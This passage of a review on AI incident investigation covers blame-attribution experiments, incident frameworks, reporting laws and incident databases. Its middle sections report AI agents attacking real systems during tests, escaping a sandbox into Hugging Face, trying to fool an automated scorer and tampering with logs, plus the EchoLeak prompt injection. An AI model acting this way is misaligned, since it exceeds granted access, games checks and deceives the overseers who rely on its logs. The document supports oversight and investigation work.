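Elish's cases show where blame went after particular accidents, but experiments can change one fact at a time. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional bank theft. In the basic version, a user tells an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI system each caused the losses, deserved blame for them and could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

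A first study with 50 participants used only this version. Participants gave the AI system an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. A second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the user had decided. Each participant read one version.

| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack a bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
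| User asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' ratings changed considerably when the AI chose the method, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. In the last version, the user only mentions wanting money for a political campaign and gives no instruction. Participants still gave that user a causal rating of 48, which is hard to justify and suggests that people look for a human contribution even when it is slight.

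The version in which the user orders the hack also shows that these ratings measure something other than but-for causation. Participants thought that removing the user would change the outcome about as much as removing the AI system. Yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause and almost 40 points higher for blame. They seem to have chosen among necessary causes by asking who had acted wrongly and freely, as people do with the match and the leaking gas pipe.

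A third study, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed, participants rated the person 83 as a cause and the AI system 57. People therefore held the human more responsible whether the human gave the order or carried it out. When the AI system asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person scored above 90 and the AI system below 30.

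Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the company discovered that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other it skipped the safety tests. Participants considered the company a major cause in both. In the scenario where the AI system chose to hack, adding the company significantly lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI system's.

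The last study described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, though the user did the same thing in both cases. A lawyer or journalist could therefore shift blame by describing a system in more or less detail. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two ratings come from separate groups recruited for different studies, and the second group was older on average.

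These results count against a common worry that autonomous AI will leave people unwilling to hold any human responsible. They are less useful for predicting a real case, because every version concerned the same kind of crime and participants read a short, undisputed account of who did what. No version included someone like the Tempe operator, whose job was to stop the system's mistakes. Carro and Lagnado cite two earlier studies in which people blamed humans less than automated vehicles, the opposite of what one would expect from a moral crumple zone.

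The developer study suggests one reason why opinion about Tempe might have shifted over time. People can hardly blame managers for decisions they haven't heard about, and the public saw the operator's face within days but waited much longer for a full account of the company's practices.

### Who accepts responsibility after AI causes harm

Responsibility can be judged by public opinion and also by what companies say after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories. It records whether each system's developer and deployer (the organisation using it) were identified and whether they were the same. It also sorts the people harmed into eight overlapping groups, such as users, employees and the general public. Two of the researchers checked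 each other's labels.

Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from a company or person allegedly responsible for the AI. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports tagged by then, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five were official, voluntary statements from a developer or deployer. The others recorded reactions from people such as victims and lawmakers, or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from the companies.

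Companies responding to AI incidents often pointed to someone else. After critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed cases or raised false alarms more often than advertised, its developer said hospitals could adjust the software themselves. Either statement might be true. A hospital that can adjust a model may share responsibility for its errors, but the developer still chose how to advertise it.

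Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, and Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had produced inaccurate historical images. Both companies admitted that something had gone wrong and promised to improve, but they gave little detail and did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

Having an identifiable company to hold responsible did not seem to lead to more responses. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and used the AI made up 45 percent of incidents in the database but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly involving deepfakes, made up 9 percent of incidents in the database but 29 percent of those with a tagged response. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and parents, police and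 members of Congress reacted.

The figures show that deepfakes provoke public reactions, but not that anonymous offenders are more accountable than large companies. Unknown developers cannot issue statements, so every response tagged for that group came from someone else. The database also depends heavily on what newspapers cover and editors add, so a response may be missing only because nobody recorded it.

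Some journalists blamed Tesla, not the drivers, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. This is an exception to the moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure. A single crash looks like one distracted driver's failure, but a series of similar crashes makes people ask what the cars have in common.

### When AI's part in an event is unclear

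In Tempe, nobody doubted that an automated system was involved, but people can also blame AI when its role is unclear. For example, if several large organisations had computer failures in the same week, the timing might make people suspect AI.

Timing alone would be weak evidence, because large computer systems fail often enough that several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance. A company's denial that its AI was at fault would not be conclusive either, because the company has an interest in avoiding blame.

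AI could also contribute indirectly to a failure. Suppose an AI tool finds a serious security flaw, and engineers install a patch the same day instead of testing it for a week. The patch crashes the system. Installing it was the trigger, and the AI tool's discovery may be a but-for cause, since without it the engineers would have had nothing to patch that day. But the tool worked correctly, and the engineers may have acted correctly too, because attackers with similar tools could have found the flaw during a week of testing. Saying that AI caused the outage would therefore be true in a narrow sense but would mislead almost anyone.

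A crime can raise the same question. Thieves might spend months deceiving a company's staff, then hijack one of the company's own AI tools and use it to steal customers' money. People who read a headline about an "AI hack" could wrongly conclude that the thieves needed an unusually capable AI system of their own.

The thieves stole the money intentionally and deserve the blame. The AI tool can be part of the causal explanation without deserving blame, as a stolen key can. Whether it was a but-for cause depends on what the thieves would have done without it. If they could have got the same access by deceiving an employee, they might have stolen the money anyway.

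The company's responsibility should be judged separately from the thieves', because the victim of a crime can still have protected its customers' money badly. Judging it requires knowing what the tool had permission to do, who approved those permissions and whether anyone had tested how it responded to hostile instructions. An account from the company that stresses the thieves' patience may be accurate, but it also makes the theft sound harder to prevent, so outsiders would need to check it against the tool's records.

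## What evidence an AI incident investigation needs

Outsiders can check a company's explanation of a failure only if the records still exist and somebody has the right to see them. Even then, they need a way to tell a well-supported explanation from one that merely sounds right.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing agent for 40 chairs and the agent orders 400. An engineer says the model misread the number. That explanation is plausible, and hurried investigators might stop there.

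An investigator would first save the request, the agent's log and the supplier's web page as it looked at the time. If the page shows that chairs come in packs of ten, the agent may have read the number correctly but missed the pack size and ordered 40 packs. The investigator would say what the agent should have done, such as order four packs, and look for a test that could disprove the engineer's explanation that the agent misread the number. If the agent reliably orders 40 chairs when they are sold singly, it can read the number and the engineer is probably wrong. If the supplier has changed the page and nobody saved a copy, the investigator should state in the report that nobody can now establish what the agent saw.

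### Sorting the possible causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups and lists the records relevant to each.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, its training method, its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation), and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). In April 2025, for example, an update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause this.

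Contextual factors are specific to the job the agent was doing. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be broken, or may give the agent more power than it needs. Information may be missing, wrong or malicious, as in a prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will follow them.

The third group, cognitive errors, covers mistakes in handling the task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add card payments to a website. The agent may overlook existing payment code, an error of observation. It may misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once. It may decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or carry out a good plan badly by leaving out error handling. Ezell and his co-authors use these labels to describe visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

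| Group | What it covers | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System documentation, change logs, logs from each part of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | Task, tools, information | User's request, material the agent read, each tool's version, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision, action | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

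A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Traces, actions, timestamps and access to the model can help with all three groups.

Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, and the other two kinds of factor make them more likely. "The agent misunderstood the request" is therefore an incomplete answer, because an investigator still has to ask what made the misunderstanding likely. The groups also overlap, since a badly chosen training reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever label best points to a fix. This is practical, but two careful analysts could classify the same cause differently.

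One proposal is for incident reports to give the exact model and version, the tools involved and any log extracts that aren't sensitive. Developers would keep the complete logs, change records and details of each tool's state in case an investigator asks for them. Keeping these records conflicts with privacy and adds storage costs. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored.

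The paper works through one case, which shows how much an investigation can depend on private records. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information was enough to establish that the scaffolding had not filtered out the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden command for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first explanation would call for a clearer separation between emails and instructions, and the second for changing how the model responds to commands it recognises as malicious. The framework is good for generating such explanations, but it has no method for judging which is more likely.

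### Why Claude attacked real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. At first Anthropic concluded that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test).

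A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different explanation. It still cited a failure of operational security, but added that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A longer assessment followed on 9 September. The noze article treated it as contradicting the July explanation. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) concluded nearly the opposite: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

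The misconfiguration was a but-for cause on either view, since a model without internet access could not have reached those systems. The disagreement is over whether Claude's false belief was also a but-for cause. In the framework's terms, one explanation is that a contextual factor led to an error of understanding, and the other is that there was an error of decision, probably rooted in training.

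The most useful record would be the reasoning trace from the moment Claude came across a sign that a target was real, such as the name of an actual company. A trace with no mention of the sign favours the first explanation, and a trace in which Claude notices the sign but explains it away favours the second.

Investigators could then restart the model from that point and tell it that the target is real. Suppose it attacks in 90 of 100 runs when told the target is simulated. If it attacks in only 2 of 100 when told the truth, the false belief explains most of the behaviour. If it attacks in 60, the belief explains much less. To test for motivated reasoning, investigators could show the same signs to copies of the model that have no task to finish. If those copies usually recognise a real company and the working copies usually don't, the task is probably distorting the model's judgement.

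Another incident counts against blaming misconfiguration for all such behaviour. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access. This incident doesn't establish what happened in the other cases, where the models had different information.

Anthropic also had trouble finding all the evidence. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and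 found no other cases as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, as it did by default with users' data, it might never have found the January incident.

### The limits of re-runs and of a model's own explanation

The attack that prompted Anthropic's search was harder to reconstruct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days.

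In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* instead gives the agents' goal as stealing solutions to a cybersecurity test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, so a stolen solution would have been of little use.

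That finding suggests running the agents again with solvable tasks. If they behave the same way, the broken tasks were not the main problem. But the outsiders could not query the main model involved, which was unreleased, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access to the model, an exact re-run would require recreating about 1,200 agents reading one another's messages, as well as another company's servers. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

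A model's own explanation has other weaknesses. Research cited by Ezell and colleagues has found that reasoning traces don't always reflect what produced the answer. Training that penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can also teach it to hide that reasoning. An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model generates it anew, often from the same transcript that an investigator can read.

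In the Hugging Face case, even the logs were suspect, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had made the log display one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues saw only small trials of this, but they could not rule out larger ones. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read most of the material, and it missed some of the tampering. Records from other sources are therefore valuable as a check. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matched the date in the transcripts.

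The investigators returned to OpenAI twice after their first visit and revised their conclusions each time. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. They had thought it meant a stage of the agents' project. They never learned why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, as they acknowledge in their report.

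The agreed scope did not cover how the agents acquired these habits. METR has proposed that a full investigation include interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, retraining without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects such work to take weeks or months.

### How aviation separates learning from liability

Air accident investigators have long faced similar problems. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and separates investigations from proceedings over blame or liability. The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the Tempe crash, can compel companies to hand over evidence. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to take part because their engineers know the aircraft best, but it excludes lawyers and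 insurers, and its own staff write the analysis.

Lawyers may not use the board's reports in civil suits for damages, but they can use the factual reports that individual investigators write. They can also question those investigators about what they observed, though not about their opinions. Victims' families can therefore sue and have their own experts draw conclusions from the same flight data. Prosecutors can bring a separate criminal case.

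This arrangement makes it easier for engineers to admit that they had worried about a part, because the board's conclusion cannot decide a lawsuit. The admission is still risky, because facts in a factual report can be damaging. Manufacturers that take part also have a stake in the result.

AI investigators could borrow the courtroom rule, but they mostly lack two powers that accompany it in aviation. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, whereas AI developers largely decide what to log and how long to keep it. The NTSB also doesn't need a company's permission to investigate. Protecting AI companies' reports from lawsuits without adding those powers would benefit the companies but give investigators very little. Speed is another difference, since the Tempe investigation took 20 months and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

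### What developers must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents. Companies may also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with its AI Act.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for first report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | No duty to publish |
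| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | Reports confidential, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
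| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports by the office |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027.

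Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. The Act also requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, which is shorter than the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident.

Which AI incidents come to light depends on how the law defines them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's "serious incident" mostly requires harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if somebody has died or been injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth,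 which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The final version of New York's law adopted California's definition and dropped an earlier one based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would fit. The agents altered their own logs, but the reasoning that investigators saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that its agents had not tried to deceive it. A regulator could reply that OpenAI used the scorer to check them. The answer depends partly on the agents' motives. The outside report on those came out on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while California's deadline is 15 days from discovery.

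For this reason, a first report can usually offer only a provisional cause. Under the Commission's template, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and root causes are left for the final report. Proposals from the OECD and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would collect detailed causal categories from the start. Provided that the final report arrives, the Commission's approach seems better suited to cases like Claude's, where the company's first explanation lasted about a month. Under the code of practice, signatories must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. That report must include a root cause analysis, but the code gives little guidance on how to do one.

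### Who investigates, and on what terms

A developer can start investigating at once and has every record, but it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. Regulators can demand documents, though Ezell and colleagues warn that they may lack the expertise to interpret them. Outside researchers can also be brought into the company, on terms that changed considerably during 2026.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve METR's post. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact non-public information but agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

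Anthropic has loosened its terms for outside reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could not veto their reports, but could require narrow redactions.

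Giving investigators more access did not let readers see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

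On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that its right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

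Critics compared these terms with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but agreed that the promise remained unmet. None of the pilots is an incident investigation, but researchers who already have clearance and know the systems could start work on an incident much sooner than a team that has to negotiate its terms first.

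Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill can be influenced in what they write, even if nothing is redacted. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face work apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB has much less reason to worry about this, because airlines cannot refuse its investigations.

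Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI's drew partly on the outsiders' work. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to check its claims.

A regulator could require a company to preserve its records and admit investigators, then leave the technical work to a group such as METR. The investigators could give the regulator the full report and publish a redacted one, so that the regulator could judge whether the redactions were fair. Power over a single company would not always be enough. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise between agents belonging to different organisations, and an investigator invited by one company has no right to the other's logs.

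## How incident databases select events and influence safety priorities

Most AI incidents never get an investigation like those into the Tempe crash or the Hugging Face attack. The main public record is often an entry in an incident database, a collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Researchers count and sort these entries, and people cite the results when they argue about which risks deserve attention first.

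### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which Richards and colleagues used to study how companies respond to harm, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), its director, McGregor, recalled rejecting "accidents" as a name for the entries because it leaves out intentional harm, and "vulnerabilities" because a vulnerability is not an event. The database was partly modeled on the CVE program, a public list of software security flaws, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

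Anyone may send AIID a report, usually a news story. Human editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the scope. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents that AIID held in May 2024.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM uses a news service to group articles about the same event and language models to select which events to keep. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which AI led directly or indirectly to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly do so.

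The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository has a wider scope that includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT takes all its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to analyze the reports, rating the severity of ten kinds of harm and suggesting possible causes.

| Database | Who selects the entries | Main source | What counts besides actual harm | Size |
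|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | Reports that anyone may submit | Near harm | About 1,600 incidents, July 2026 |
| AIM | Language models | News, gathered automatically | Plausible future harm, stored as a hazard | About 17,000 incidents and hazards, September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Human reviewers | News and public submissions | Potential harm and controversies | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, September 2024 |
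| MIT tracker | Nobody separately | AIID | As in AIID | As in AIID |

AIM has about ten times as many entries as AIID, but it doesn't record ten times as many harms. In spring 2026, more than a third of its entries were hazards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIM also tends to split one incident into several entries and to include general articles about a trend.

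### How a harm drops out

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass through before it appears in a database: detection, recognition as an AI failure, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and a check that it is within scope. They say databases are likely to miss, for example, the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

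Someone has to detect a harm before a database can record it. A rejected loan applicant may not know that the bank approved someone with the same income in the next postcode. She also has to suspect the software rather than her own finances. The bank's monitoring may not help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

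Even if the bank has kept the scores, somebody who knows about them has to disclose the problem. The bank has good reason not to, because a record of harm can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The AI Incident Database gives this as the main reason companies have not become its most prolific contributors, even though they understand their own failures best. Most of the reports that companies are legally required to send to regulators stay confidential.

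The story then has to reach a database. AIM may include it if a news outlet covers it, while AIID depends on someone submitting it. Most of the outlets that AIID's reports come from are American or British.

Even a well-publicised story can be turned down at the last stage, because AIID requires an event. In 2022 it set up a separate category, called issues, for risks that had not yet led to one. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that reports of such risks had been piling up in the review queue. Under the current rules, a study showing that a bank's model disadvantages whole postcodes would be an issue, not an incident, unless it identified particular decisions. The best evidence of discrimination is often statistical, so many of the cases that researchers can demonstrate most convincingly do not count as incidents.

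Differences at each stage compound. If 90 percent of cases of one kind of harm get through each of the six stages, about 53 percent reach the database, compared with fewer than 2 percent for a kind of harm where half get through each stage. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is close to the first kind, because the death, the police report and the television coverage help it through most of the stages, while the loan refusals are closer to the second.

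### The causal judgement needed for entry

AIID's definition covers events "where an AI system is implicated", so an editor has to judge the cause before creating an entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Like other but-for tests, this one can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same harm. If a bank uses a model to refuse applicants whom a clerk following its old rules would also have refused, the model arguably fails the test even though it made every decision.

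Under the guide, an event can qualify even if the implicated system was not the only or main cause and its developer did nothing wrong. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

Classifying an event as near harm requires a second causal judgement, about what prevented the harm. The event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and stops itself, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This excludes routine shutdowns, but also cases where the safeguard only just worked, from which engineers could learn a lot.

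In AIM, language models make these judgements. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, a larger one sorts the rest, and the models repeat the process for each news article. The event gets the most common label among its articles, so it is classified as a hazard if two out of three articles describe a hazard. Three articles based on one agency story count as three votes, although they contain only one piece of evidence.

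Databases can also differ on what counts as harm caused by AI. AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines that powered a data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that no AI application produced the smog. AIID's editors would probably agree, since they exclude cases where AI is merely the purpose of an activity. The OECD's definition arguably includes the smog, because it covers environmental harm that the development of an AI system indirectly leads to. The turbines might not have run without AI, so the but-for test alone doesn't settle whether the smog counts as caused by AI.

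### One crash under four taxonomies

When Agarwal and Nene compared the AIID and AIAAIC databases, neither had a basic field for an incident's cause or severity. Those labels mostly come from taxonomies that researchers apply afterwards. Some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by harm. The table shows how four of them might label the Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg.

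| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Likely label for the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Technical cause | Failure to track and predict a pedestrian's path |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether intentionally, and when | Human or AI, unintentional, before or after deployment |
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Kind of harm | Tangible harm to physical health, which occurred |
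| MIT domain taxonomy | Area of risk | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The second row shows how much people can disagree. Someone who follows the National Transportation Safety Board's statement of probable cause would choose "human", because the operator was not watching the road, while someone who starts with the software would choose "AI". The timing could be "before deployment", because the car was a test car, or "after deployment", because it was on a public road.

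The choice of taxonomy also determines which incidents look alike. Sorting by harm would put the Tempe crash beside a case in which a medical chatbot injured a patient, while sorting by technical failure might put it beside one in which a security camera mistook one object for another. Neither group would contain many cases in which a company left one employee alone with a dull monitoring task, although those cases may be the most useful comparison for preventing another death.

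AIID hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety is good, unlike conflicting legal definitions, which leave companies with conflicting duties. But they note that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database, so a category's total may reflect which entries have been labelled.

### Why counts mislead

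AIID added 101 numbered incidents from August to October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. For May to July 2026, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148, an increase of almost half. It would be natural to conclude that AI had become more dangerous, but the number of records depends on three things:

recorded incidents = reporting rate × exposure × harm rate

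Exposure is the number of uses that could go wrong, the harm rate is the share of those uses that cause harm, and the reporting rate is the share of harms that reach the database. If people use a system a million times in one year, 0.1 percent of uses cause harm, and 2 percent of those 1,000 harms reach the database, the database records 20 incidents.

The next year it records 40. Use has tripled to 3 million, and the reporting rate has risen by half to 3 percent. The 40 records therefore represent about 1,333 harms, or 0.044 percent of uses. Although records have doubled, the harm rate has fallen by about 56 percent:

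2 / (3 × 1.5) = 0.44

The total number of harms has still risen by a third, which matters to the people harmed. If journalists had lost interest and the reporting rate had halved to 1 percent, the same 40 records would represent 4,000 harms, and the harm rate would have risen by a third. The count alone can't show which of these cases occurred.

The OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is useful context for the rising count of incidents, but it compares incidents with the number of articles, not with how much AI is used. A year with many product launches would generate more AI news and so lower the share, even if AI systems were no safer.

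*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio of AI incidents to AI use. Its incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits and two AI companies' disclosures, and its use index combines figures such as the number of users and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so the ratio fell by just over 80 percent. It also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data series.

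Dividing reported incidents by use accounts for changes in how much AI is used, but the result still depends on both how often AI causes harm and how often that harm is reported. If newspapers cover a smaller share of AI failures as those failures become familiar, the ratio falls even if safety hasn't improved. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting affects the AIID series. Their other series have different problems, since a company may ban more accounts because it has become better at finding abuse. The fall is large enough to make some real improvement in safety plausible, but it doesn't show how much.

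### A test on chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately, which first requires a precise question. In their main example, they consider conversations in which people in the United States asked a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

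A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, with one harm each. For 2025, it found 12 entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, which combine many cases. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Most of the other entries were single cases or safety tests.

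AIM gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite entries and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The databases show a rise from one to three in the number of cases, or from two to 110,025 in the number of harms.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimate of weekly US chatbot users, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

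| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per conversation (harm rate) | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

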